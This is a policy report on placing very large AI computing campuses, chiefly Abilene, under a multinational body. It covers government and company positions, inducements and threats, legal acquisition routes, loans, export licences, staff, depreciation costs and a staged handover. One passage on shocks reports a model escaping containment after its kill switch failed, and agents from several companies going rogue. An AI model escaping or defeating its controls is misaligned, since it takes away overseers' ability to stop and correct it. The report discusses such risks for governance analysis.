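China speaks much more warmly about international institutions. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Beijing suggested basing it in Shanghai. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's diplomacy as a campaign that threatens American leadership in technology.

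Xi has said less about slowing down AI than the contrast with Trump suggests. At the White House in September, he said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times reads this as some openness to setting boundaries, but Xi did not propose a limit on computing power or a pause in training.

An organisation for cooperation could hold conferences, train officials and share models without foreigners entering Huawei's campus at Horinger. International oversight within the United Nations could also leave each government to supervise its own companies. These positions give foreigners no role at Chinese sites, and a cap would be difficult to negotiate without such a role.

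China would benefit substantially from a facility cap on favourable terms. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would affect many American campuses and few or no Chinese ones. Joining a joint body might also give Chinese researchers time on American chips that export controls now keep from them. China has criticised those controls for years.

Beijing would lose secrecy. Inspectors who counted chips at Chinese sites would learn how well the domestic chips performed and what the army was using them for. They would also find smuggled chips, and an inspector with a list of Nvidia serial numbers could identify the traders who had supplied them. Any deal would probably have to include an amnesty for hardware acquired before the treaty.

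China already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as other member states do. Beijing accepted this as part of a treaty with the same rules for everyone. It would be more likely to open its AI sites on those terms than in exchange for a favour such as access to better chips, especially since that access is becoming less valuable to it. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own.

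American policy is also moving away from the kind of joint campus that would appeal to China. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened controls on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would instead require giving China a guaranteed right to use chips on American soil.

### The slowdown talks of autumn 2026

For a few weeks in September, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development looked possible. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had just made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed in mid-September. Several industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown because they feared that AI would begin to improve itself and that people might lose control of it. Worries about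 catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming Trump-Xi summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the summit in Washington produced a bilateral channel for incidents, as well as talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the American government's current name for all AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but said "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that there were no major breakthroughs, but the analysts it cites thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

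Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

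Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The autumn talks gave each government a way to tell the other about an accident, but they led to no slowdown or cap and did not address the control of campuses. This channel would be valuable after a shock, because officials who already know one another could move quickly. Exchanges on testing might also give the two countries a common idea of which abilities are dangerous, which a joint body would need before it could decide what to keep off its machines.

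The Cold War suggests which agreements might follow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Seven weeks later they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. They did not agree to limit the number of missiles until 1972. Like the 1963 ban, a cap on the size of AI sites could be checked from a distance, since satellites can find large buildings and their cooling equipment. The computing inside, like underground tests, would be harder to verify without inspections. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on a crude cap well before they could agree to share control of a campus.

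### Gulf states

The Gulf states have done more to obtain American chips than to promote international control. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. When complete, it would be similar in scale to Abilene and would probably exceed any cap that Abilene exceeded.

Gulf rulers want an industry that will outlast oil, and they value the security ties that come with American investment. If their AI campuses were converted, they would lose prestige and perhaps part of the income. They would give up less control than the hosts of a campus in Texas would, though, because they have already accepted a foreign operator and American conditions on how the chips may be used. State-backed companies often own the campuses, and a ruling family can commit those companies without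 a long fight in parliament.

This makes a Gulf campus a plausible first conversion. The host might agree in exchange for a seat on the joint body, a fixed share of the computing time and a promise of replacement chips. But the chips are there under American export licences, so Washington could stop the transfer. It might accept shared control more readily for a campus in Abu Dhabi than for one in Texas, particularly if it worried about who else was using the machines.

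The location is a drawback. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz has fallen sharply since the American war with Iran began, according to ABC News. A joint body would have to consider whether its members could protect a campus so close to the conflict and get spare parts to it.

### Mid-sized states

States without large AI sites would lose little from conversion and could gain access to machines they cannot afford. Their leaders have mostly asked for less than joint control of data centres. At the United Nations in September, Secretary-General António Guterres called on the leading AI countries to share information about safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. President Lula of Brazil wanted regulation of large technology companies.

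The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is more ambitious but takes a different approach, in which "bridge powers" would build new capacity for a frontier laboratory of their own. Its great political advantage is that its members could carry out the whole plan without asking the US government for anything. However, it would leave the campuses above the cap unchanged.

The blueprint could still prepare the way for conversion. A joint body with no staff or experience would struggle to convince a host state or company to hand over a $31 billion campus. A partnership that had already run a smaller site for a few years would have administrators, security rules and a method of dividing computing time among its members. It would also have shown whether those members could agree on what to train, whereas Euratom's members failed to agree on a shared program. To take over Abilene, the partnership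 would have to relax its rule against relying on foreign hardware or admit the United States.

Conversion could also become less attractive to the bridge powers if they had a good laboratory of their own, because they might prefer to spend their money there instead of on a share in an American site. Ispra lost its members' support in much the same way, because each had a national programme.

The mid-sized states may not stay together. According to the headline of Constantin's report on the June G7 summit, Canada accepted an American-led coalition on AI. A country that depends on American chips and American defence has good reason to take such an offer, even if it would prefer a body in which it had an equal vote. These governments would mostly need evidence that a joint body would give them more than renting from American cloud companies to change their minds.

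### AI developers

The heads of the leading laboratories are more open to international arrangements than their government is. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the idea of a CERN-like collaboration. In June, at a private lunch during the G7 summit in France, he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on two anonymous people who knew of the discussions and spoke to CNBC, reports that no binding commitments followed.

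Only the CERN-like collaboration comes close to international control, and even that could mean only shared research on new machines. The coalition and the testing forum would write or apply standards, while the companies would keep their campuses. The same is true of the self-regulatory standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

Some companies have also begun to slow down on their own. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is evidence that a developer will accept some commercial loss for safety. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, can end it, and has not given anyone else a say over its computers. If anything, such voluntary restraint gives a company a better argument against outside control.

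Developers that own their machines would lose more from a conversion than those that rent them. Google owns most of the chips it uses, so if it handed over a campus it would lose the hardware as well as the computing time. OpenAI rents Abilene from Oracle, so it could give up the lease, copy its model weights to another site and carry on, if it found enough capacity below the cap. Hassabis is therefore committing to more when he endorses a CERN for AI than Altman would be.

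Host states and companies would both worry about their trade secrets and about rivals. A developer that converted its campus alone would give its competitors an advantage, so no company is likely to volunteer. A rule that applied to every oversized campus on the same day would remove that objection. Developers would also want guaranteed computing time during the changeover and some assurance that foreign engineers at the joint body could not read their training code.

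### Chip owners, landlords and lenders

The White House meeting in September brought together the companies that make models, plus Nvidia. Duball's list of signatories does not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. Of the companies involved in the Abilene campus, OpenAI signed, but those that own the chips and developed the buildings did not. Inviting this group made sense for a promise about how models behave, but it would leave out most of the parties whose signatures a conversion would need.

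The entries below are inferences from each party's role at Abilene.

| Party | What it would lose | What might win its consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Its chips and the income from OpenAI's lease | A purchase at a fair price, or a long lease to the joint body |
| OpenAI | A million H100-equivalents in one place | Computing time elsewhere, and the same rule for its rivals |
| Crusoe and Lancium | Fees and rent from further growth | A contract to maintain the site |
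| Lenders | Their claim on the chips and on the rent | Early repayment, or a guarantee from the member states |
| Nvidia | Sales to ever larger campuses | Orders for replacement chips and for smaller sites |

Lenders may have the strongest position. Loan contracts commonly let a lender demand repayment if the borrower sells the collateral or comes under new control. A lender could therefore hold up a sale for reasons unrelated to AI policy, even if Oracle, OpenAI and the American government all wanted it.

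Lenders may also be the easiest to satisfy, because they only want to be paid. A joint body backed by the treasuries of several rich states would be a safer debtor than most AI companies. The main difficulty is that international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, so a lender would want the joint body to waive that immunity for the loan.

Cloud companies sell computing power to many customers, and a large site is worth more to them as part of a network than alone, so giving one up would mean losing more than a building. A company with several oversized campuses might give up one if it could keep the others by splitting them into smaller sites. A company with most of its AI business at a few very large campuses does not have that option and would resist harder.

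Campus owners would have more reason to sell once a cap became law. Before then, an owner would compare the joint body's offer with years of profit from a working campus, and would be foolish to sell cheaply. Afterwards, an owner who refused the offer would have to remove chips, cut the network or close, so the same offer would look much better, and lenders would start pressing the owner to take it. Governments that tried to convert campuses voluntarily before agreeing on a cap would therefore pay more than if they had agreed on one first.

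### Inducements and threats

Since most of the campuses are American, the hardest task is getting the United States to agree. The table covers the main inducements and threats that appear in the published proposals or follow from them. Its verdicts are judgments based on events up to early December 2026.

| Inducement or threat | Credible now? | Credible after a shock? |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership of the joint body | For common standards, not for transferring a campus | Yes, if the campus stays on American soil |
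| Verified limits on Chinese sites | No, since nobody has agreed on inspections | Yes, and probably the strongest offer |
| Money from partner states | Barely | Yes, if the shock is financial |
| Allies withholding chips or chip-making machines | No | Perhaps, but it would work slowly |
| China restricting rare earths | Yes, to win trade concessions | Yes, with a risk of hardening American views |
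| Sabotage of data centres | Not as an open threat | Yes, and very dangerous |

Offering the United States the leading role would best match what Washington already wants. Helberg's partnerships are open to friendly market economies, and Amodei and Hassabis have asked for the United States to be in charge. Belfield's proposal would fit these preferences because it gives Washington the final decisions. But if the offer gave the United States too much control, the other members would have little say, which would defeat the purpose of multinational control. At Angarsk, for example, Russia led the centre so completely that its partners had no influence over the plant.

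Limits on Chinese sites, with inspectors at places such as Horinger, would partly address the administration's argument that the United States needs large campuses to keep China from getting ahead. But under most caps, the United States would give up far more computing power than China. American negotiators would probably also want the limits to cover smaller Chinese sites and the factories that make Chinese chips.

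Money from partners is a weak inducement while investors are eager to fund data centres, but it would be a much stronger one after a crash. If customers stopped paying, lenders would be left with chips that lost value every month, and a joint body with public funds might be the only serious buyer. An economic shock could therefore make conversion possible even if no one changed their mind about AI safety.

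The allies have power over the supply of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. These countries could in theory refuse to supply the United States until it joined. They are very unlikely to do so today, because they rely on American military protection and their own companies would lose their best customers. The chips already at Abilene would also keep working, so an embargo would take years to have its full effect and would be better suited to stopping the next campus than to gaining control of an existing one.

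China has shown that restricting supplies can get Washington's attention. In response to American tariffs in 2025, it placed export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. Rare earth shipments were still on the agenda when the two countries' leaders met in September 2026 and extended their trade truce by two months. This is evidence of leverage over trade, but sharing control of America's most valuable computers is a much larger demand. An American president who agreed to it under pressure would have trouble getting the treaty through the Senate.

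*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the most extreme threat, arguing that states could deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat becomes more believable as the stakes rise, because a state that expected to be permanently overpowered might well take the risk. But it is more likely to lead the United States to build air defences around the Abilene campus than to accept joint control of it. The same reasoning would work better as an inducement to share control, since China would have less reason to attack a campus that its own engineers helped to run.

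A moderate shock has already occurred. Shortly before the Joint Commitment, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Agents from several companies had also gone rogue. The United States responded with a voluntary agreement that carried no penalties, and China and the United States set up a channel for reporting such incidents. To change the American position on international control, a shock would have to be much worse, or would have to convince people that national oversight had been tried and had failed.

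Even a very large shock might not be enough to win consent. The American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy came less than a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they still failed. The bombs made international control a serious subject, but each government still wanted the same things as before, and the opportunity was short. Governments that hoped to use a future opening would need to have a draft treaty, a list of campuses and an agreed way of valuing them ready beforehand.

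## Transferring the land, chips, contracts and staff

Even with a signed treaty, a joint body would not control the machines at Abilene until somebody reassigned the leases, dealt with the loans, changed the passwords and hired the people who repair the cooling pumps. Published proposals for joint AI projects barely address this work. Company deals, American property law and the Euratom handovers are better guides, but none covers a whole AI campus, so many of the steps here are inferences.

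### Five ways to acquire a campus

The joint body could buy a campus, or the owner could contribute it in return for shares. The owner could also keep title and grant a long lease. The host state could buy or take the campus and transfer it to the joint body, or a temporary trustee could run it while the parties decided who should have it. The ratings in the table are judgments for a large American campus with several owners and lenders.

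| Route | Speed | Cost to the joint body at the start | Reversibility | Owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Slow, because creditors and landlords must agree | Highest | Poor, since someone would have to buy the campus back | Needed |
| Contribution for shares | Slow, because the parties must agree on a value and on votes | Low | Fair, if the agreement has exit terms | Needed |
| Long lease | Moderate | Low, with rent to follow | Good, because title stays put | Needed |
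| Purchase or taking by the host state, then transfer | Slow until Congress passes a law, then fast | High, unless the host state pays | Poor | Needed for a purchase, not for a taking |
| Temporary trustee | Fastest | Low | Best | Not needed, if the law allows it |

Buying the campus suits a joint body that plans to train frontier models with its own staff, because no outside owner of the chips could then object to a computing job or repossess the machines. But the buyer bears the full loss in value as the chips age.

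Meta (2025) describes a contribution for shares at Hyperion, the campus it is building in Louisiana. Meta put land and half-built structures into a joint venture owned 80 per cent by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20 per cent by Meta. The funds paid in about $7 billion, and Meta received about $3 billion in cash. The deal gave the funds most of the ownership but very little control, because Meta manages the property and leases back the whole campus. To control a campus, a joint body would need the contribution without the leaseback.

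A contributor that stays on as a shareholder will also want a say in how the joint venture is run. *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure*, a paper by Bayarte and Bhargava from the consultancy Ankura, finds that such ventures tend to deadlock over which customers to serve, who gets capacity and when to invest. It cites an older McKinsey finding that half of all joint ventures disappoint their owners. A contribution probably works best when the owner is a public body, as at Petten, or a company that will accept dividends without voting rights.

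AI chips are already commonly leased. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, describes a deal in which a company managed by the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment and lease it to SpaceX. SpaceX pays 15 per cent of the price at the start and the rest over 19 quarters. A joint body could sign the same kind of contract to use chips without owning them. The main benefit would be spreading out the cost. A lease on these terms wouldn't protect the body from obsolescence, because the user pays the full cost of the equipment in under five years.

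A taking by the host state suits cases where most parties have agreed and one is holding out. The American government normally gets condemned land free of mortgages, and creditors claim against the money it pays, so it doesn't need lenders' consent. Under a 1931 statute, title to land passes as soon as the government files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price. That procedure doesn't cover chips, which are movable property, so Congress would have to pass a new law for them. The Constitution requires just compensation, usually market value, and the law should state whether valuers should assume the cap exists.

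The president could not order the transfer without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because he lacked that authority. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', is a doubtful basis for the transfer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, finds that the Act's ambiguities could favor either side. Taking a company's computers would go much further than making it supply a service.

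A taking must also be for public use. A legal scholar writing in Fortune (2026) asks whether a power line that serves a private data centre passes that test. The government would probably have a stronger case for taking a campus it had promised by treaty to hand over, but opponents would certainly sue. Local officials are already testing the public-use requirement. Nashville's mayor has moved to condemn land to keep a data centre off it, according to *Stealing land in data center fight*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece arguing that the city deserves to lose in court.

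A temporary trustee is best suited to an emergency. In September 2008 an American regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac over a weekend and left the shares with their owners. Both companies were still under its control more than fifteen years later. A trustee can keep a campus running and enforce a freeze on training, but is poorly placed to change the purpose of the site or spend billions on new chips. The law that appoints one should therefore set an end date and specify who gets the campus afterwards.

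The joint body can acquire different assets in different ways. At Abilene, it could take a long lease on the land, buy the buildings and lease the chips for a few years, with compulsory acquisition as a fallback if anyone refused.

### The chain of consents at Abilene

Lancium provides the land and power infrastructure and leases the ground to a joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. The venture leases the buildings to Oracle, which serves OpenAI.

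Most of these parties have their own financiers. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) mentions a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan arranged for the first phase. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) reports that a consortium led by the bank lent another $7.1 billion for the second phase. Lancium has raised $600 million for its part, according to Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025).

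A joint body that wanted the whole campus would therefore need at least these agreements:

1. Lancium's consent to a new tenant on its land, and probably its financiers' consent.
2. A sale of the buildings by Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary.
3. Repayment of the construction loans, or the banks' consent to a new borrower.
4. Oracle's surrender of its lease and a sale or lease of its chips, with the consent of anyone who has lent against them.
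5. OpenAI's agreement to end or change its contract with Oracle.

JPMorgan could not give the banks' consent alone, because releasing the collateral for a loan from several banks commonly requires all of them to agree. Microsoft, which took up the neighbouring site, might also have to sign something. Microsoft's lease covers six planned buildings, according to Lockwood, who keeps a list of AI data centres. If these share a substation or an access road with the Stargate buildings, the joint body would have to divide the shared infrastructure.

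The parties would probably disagree about the price. Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, citing a 2025 *Financial Times* report, put the cost of the chips alone at $40 billion, but Epoch AI later estimated the cost of the entire campus at $31.2 billion. Oracle has the invoices, so the joint body should insist on seeing them before making an offer.

Bonds can be more difficult than bank loans because they have more holders. The investment firm PIMCO's funds were the majority investors in Hyperion's $27.3 billion offering, according to Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that advised them. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, and that their A+ credit rating reflects Meta's backing. Meta's leases have a first term of four years, though Meta has promised the venture a capped payment if Meta leaves under certain conditions in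 the first 16 years. If a joint body replaced Meta as the tenant, the bondholders would lose much of the backing they rely on, and the member states would have to offer their own guarantee.

One party's refusal could also affect those that had already agreed. In *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, Hoffman (2026) describes AI finance as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, in which one failure can cause losses for backers and insurers. The joint body should therefore make each agreement conditional on all the others and complete them all on the same day.

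### Land, loans and power

Reassigning dozens of contracts is slow, so the joint body might try to buy the companies that hold them instead. A lease, for example, normally stays in force when the tenant gets new shareholders. But contracts often include change-of-control clauses, which let the other party object, renegotiate or leave if the company is sold, so the joint body would still need the consent of those parties.

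Lancium would sign a consent to the transfer of the land lease and a statement that the present tenant had not broken it. State regulators would have to put the air permits for the gas turbines in the new operator's name. Local governments would have to agree to carry over any tax incentives, unless the host agreement made the joint body exempt from tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt data centre, or over $3 billion for a gigawatt if they scale in proportion to capacity.

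Repaying Abilene's construction loans would take about $9.4 billion, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost. Loans against chips are harder to take over because their lenders often rely on payments from a particular customer. CoreWeave, a cloud company, pays an effective interest rate of 7 per cent on the loan secured on its contract with Meta and between 9 and 15 per cent on loans it guarantees itself, according to Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter. A joint body that ended a customer's contract would have to repay any loan that depended on it or promise to rent the machines itself.

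The customer's contract may also be shorter than the loan. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, describes a $2.6 billion loan that runs two years longer than the contracts. In such a case, a joint body's long-term commitment to use the campus could make the lenders safer than they are now.

The power contracts need at least as much care as the buildings. A campus that generates power on site depends on agreements for gas, turbine maintenance and the grid connection, and the joint body would have to take over each of them or sign a new one. Losing a place on the grid could cause years of delay, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the usual wait for connecting new power projects at two to three years in Texas and five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Bayarte and Bhargava advise partners to record who supplies the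 power and to include step-in rights, which let one partner take over the work if the other misses its milestones. At Abilene, such a right would let the joint body run the gas plant if the supplier withdrew.

### Chips and export licences

A change of owner alone would not make the chips at Abilene an export, as long as they stayed in Texas. The American licence rule for Chinese-controlled buyers covers destinations outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm. Foreign control would still require other approvals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, could demand conditions or recommend that the president block the deal. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country, so some of the joint body's engineers might need licences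 to study the equipment they would run.

A converted campus in Abu Dhabi would be a harder case. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says a licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever the chips are. A treaty organisation has member states instead of a parent company. The rule would probably apply if the organisation had its seat in Shanghai, but it is not obvious that it would if the seat were in Geneva and China were one of thirty members. In either case, the controls that Washington introduced in November on overseas data centres with Chinese customers could apply once Chinese members began using the machines.

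The US government already has a model for the conditions it might set. According to Baker McKenzie, since January 2026 it has considered sales to China of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Sellers must arrange independent testing in the United States and check who will be using the chips remotely. The chips at Abilene are more powerful than the H200, so this policy would not cover them automatically. The best solution would be for the American law implementing the treaty to license the joint body's staff, spare parts and replacement chips in a single clause. Without that clause, the joint body could wait months for permission to repair a campus it owns.

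### Software, data and model weights

The joint body would need licences for the software that runs the chips and the network, a contract for updates and a stock of spare parts. A machine of this size needs constant repair. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100 chips 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 400,000 chips would have about 190 such faults a day. A gap of even two weeks between the old maintenance contract and the new one would leave many machines out of service.

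Transferring the campus should not automatically transfer customers' data. If the campus gets a new purpose, OpenAI would move the data to another site, and technicians would wipe the disks and certify that each one had been wiped. If the campus keeps running the same service for the public, the data could stay, but the customers' contracts would have to name the joint body as the new operator. European law, for example, requires a customer's authorisation before a cloud company passes personal data to another subcontractor.

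The treaty would have to settle whether OpenAI removes its model weights or hands them over. Removal would be quick. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary ten-gigabit connection can copy in about half an hour. The joint body would then check that nothing remained on the disks. It would not need to know where else OpenAI kept copies, because it had not asked for exclusive control of the weights.

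A handover takes more work. OpenAI would license the model and deliver the files, and the joint body would need to confirm that it had received the right model. Its engineers could ask the delivered copy and OpenAI's public service the same questions and compare the answers. This would show whether OpenAI had delivered a weaker model under the same name, but not whether it had kept back a better one that it had never released. To check for an unreleased model, the joint body would have to rely on training logs and interviews with staff.

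If the joint body kept servers in several countries, moving the weights between them might also require a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a January 2025 rule that put controls on closed weights, which are those a developer doesn't publish. Four months later, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements, but a later administration could revive them.

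### Staff and security clearances

Employees can't be sold with a building, so the joint body would have to offer each person a job, and the best ones would have offers from other companies. The site itself needs fairly few people for its size. Meta expects its large Hyperion campus to support just over 500 operational jobs. The people who manage training runs mostly work elsewhere and are much harder to replace. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, accepts that a determined government could change the law to take one over, but calls these labs "fickle and temperamental beasts".

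Security clearances could block the transfer. If some of the staff do classified work for the American government, their employer needs a clearance too, and a foreign-controlled employer can keep one only if it accepts restrictions. Under the strictest of these, American citizens with clearances exercise the foreign owner's votes and keep the owner away from the secret work. A joint body that agreed to this would own the campus without controlling it. The campus would therefore have to move its classified work, and any machines that had stored secret data, elsewhere before the handover.

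### What two years of talks would cost

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Chips and other computing hardware account for $30 billion, and buildings, power and cooling for most of the other $14 billion. A one-gigawatt campus would be close in size to today's largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Abilene third.

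Suppose that the campus is new when talks begin, that the talks last two years, and that each asset loses the same amount of value every year. The long-lived assets last 15 years, the length of Oracle's lease at Abilene. The life of the hardware is more uncertain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years, while CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six. If the hardware lasts *L* years, the value of the campus in billions of dollars after *t* years is:

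30 × (1 − *t*/*L*) + 14 × (1 − *t*/15)

| Life of the hardware | Hardware value lost in two years | Long-lived value lost | Value left, from $44 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $15.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $27.1 billion |
| 5 years | $12.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $30.1 billion |
| 6 years | $10.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $32.1 billion |

The campus would lose between 27 and 38 per cent of its value during two years of talks, nearly all of it through depreciation of the hardware. If the hardware has a five-year life, the loss is about $580 million a month.

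Other estimates of the starting cost change the amounts more than the pattern. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein attributes a smaller share of the cost, about 58 per cent, to computing hardware. On Bernstein's figures, the two-year loss with a five-year hardware life would be about $10 billion, or 29 per cent.

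Straight-line depreciation is a simplification, because a chip's market value depends on which other chips are for sale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a chip's rental price to fall as newer chips come out, and they note that it might fall faster now that Nvidia releases a new generation every year instead of every two years. A chip shortage would slow the fall.

A campus that keeps running during the talks earns its owner money while the hardware loses value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A gigawatt site would bring in close to $2 billion at the same prices. Governments that switched the campus off would lose that income as well as the hardware's best years, so an interim freeze should stop only new frontier training.

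On the same figures, an owner might drag out the talks even if the contract lowered the purchase price by $580 million a month, because its sales of up to $2 billion a month could more than cover that loss and its running costs. A firm date for the cap to take effect would put more pressure on the owner than a falling price. The joint body still needs the price formula, because if it agreed on $44 billion at the first meeting and paid that two years later, it would overpay by about $14 billion.

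Most campuses would not be new when talks began. The first building at Abilene started running around September 2025. If talks opened in January 2027 and took two years, its chips would be more than three years old at signing and have about a third of their value left, assuming a five-year life.

### Paying for the next set of chips

A joint body that spent its whole budget on the purchase would soon own an obsolete site. In the example, the campus is worth $9.3 billion after five years, all of it in buildings, power and cooling. A building that lasts 15 years needs its hardware replaced twice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that newer chips do more work per watt but cost less for the same work, and that these trends roughly cancel out, though with high uncertainty. Refilling a gigawatt of server space would therefore cost about $30 billion each time. To do so every five years, the joint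 body would have to set aside about $6 billion a year, which is nearly as much in today's money as Euratom spent on research in its entire first decade.

In Epoch AI's separate model of yearly costs, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity and staff. That rises to $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A facility cap would slow obsolescence somewhat. Chips keep their speed as they age, and companies replace them mostly because competitors have better ones. If nobody else could build a site above the cap, an old campus would remain unusually powerful, and the joint body could reasonably keep its chips until failures or electricity costs made them too expensive to run. Hardware will still wear out, and vendors eventually stop supporting old models.

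Replacing the chips could also take the campus further above the cap. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, refilling Abilene at the same power would raise it from about one million H100-equivalents to two million. The treaty could instead freeze the campus's total computing power. The joint body would then need only half as much electricity, could leave half the halls empty, and would spend less because it would buy fewer chips.

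The founding agreement should settle how the members will fund the next set of chips before they pay for the first. They could pay into a reserve every year or sign leases that end on different dates. Staggered leases are already possible, because SpaceX's leases start on the day the equipment arrives, according to The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). They would let the joint body replace the chips in one building at a time without shutting down the campus.

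### A staged handover

No one has handed an AI campus over to a joint body, so the failures in the table are inferred from company deals and the Euratom transfers.

| Stage | What shows that it is complete | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and inventory | An independent count of the chips matches the purchase and power records, and every contract is on file | Somebody turns out to have an undisclosed claim |
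| Freeze on new frontier runs | Job logs and power records show no run above the training limit for a full month | The developer rushes through one last large run |
| Interim operator | The joint body's own staff have run the site alone for a month | The interim operator becomes permanent |
| Acceptance | All consents are signed, old passwords no longer work, and a test job runs at the promised speed | The joint body accepts a site that cannot do the planned work |

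The inventory is tedious but feasible. If Abilene's roughly 400,000 chips sit in racks of 72, there are about 5,600 racks. At ten minutes a rack, ten teams could read all the serial numbers in about twelve working days. Checking the contracts would take longer, since a leasing company or lender may have a claim on machines that appear to belong to Oracle. The joint body should start asking for consents at this stage, because some will take months.

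A freeze should begin on the day governments announce it. With three months' notice, a developer could train the model that other governments were worried about. Training runs already under way could finish under inspection or stop at a saved checkpoint. Inspectors would also have to look for a large run disguised as several small ones, which they could do by comparing the jobs' code and data.

During the third stage, Oracle would keep running the machines, but on the joint body's instructions. The joint body's engineers would work alongside Oracle's and gradually take over the administrators' credentials. Six months would be a better target than Petten's four years, since each month uses up about $580 million of value in the gigawatt example. Thirty months, the length of the planned transition at Ispra, would use up over $17 billion.

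This stage is probably the most likely to stall. If the joint body can't recruit enough engineers, extending Oracle's contract will always be easier than risking a breakdown, and Oracle will go on running the campus. Setting an end date helps only if the joint body starts hiring well before the handover. A month of running the site without Oracle's help should include stopping a computing job and recovering from a power cut.

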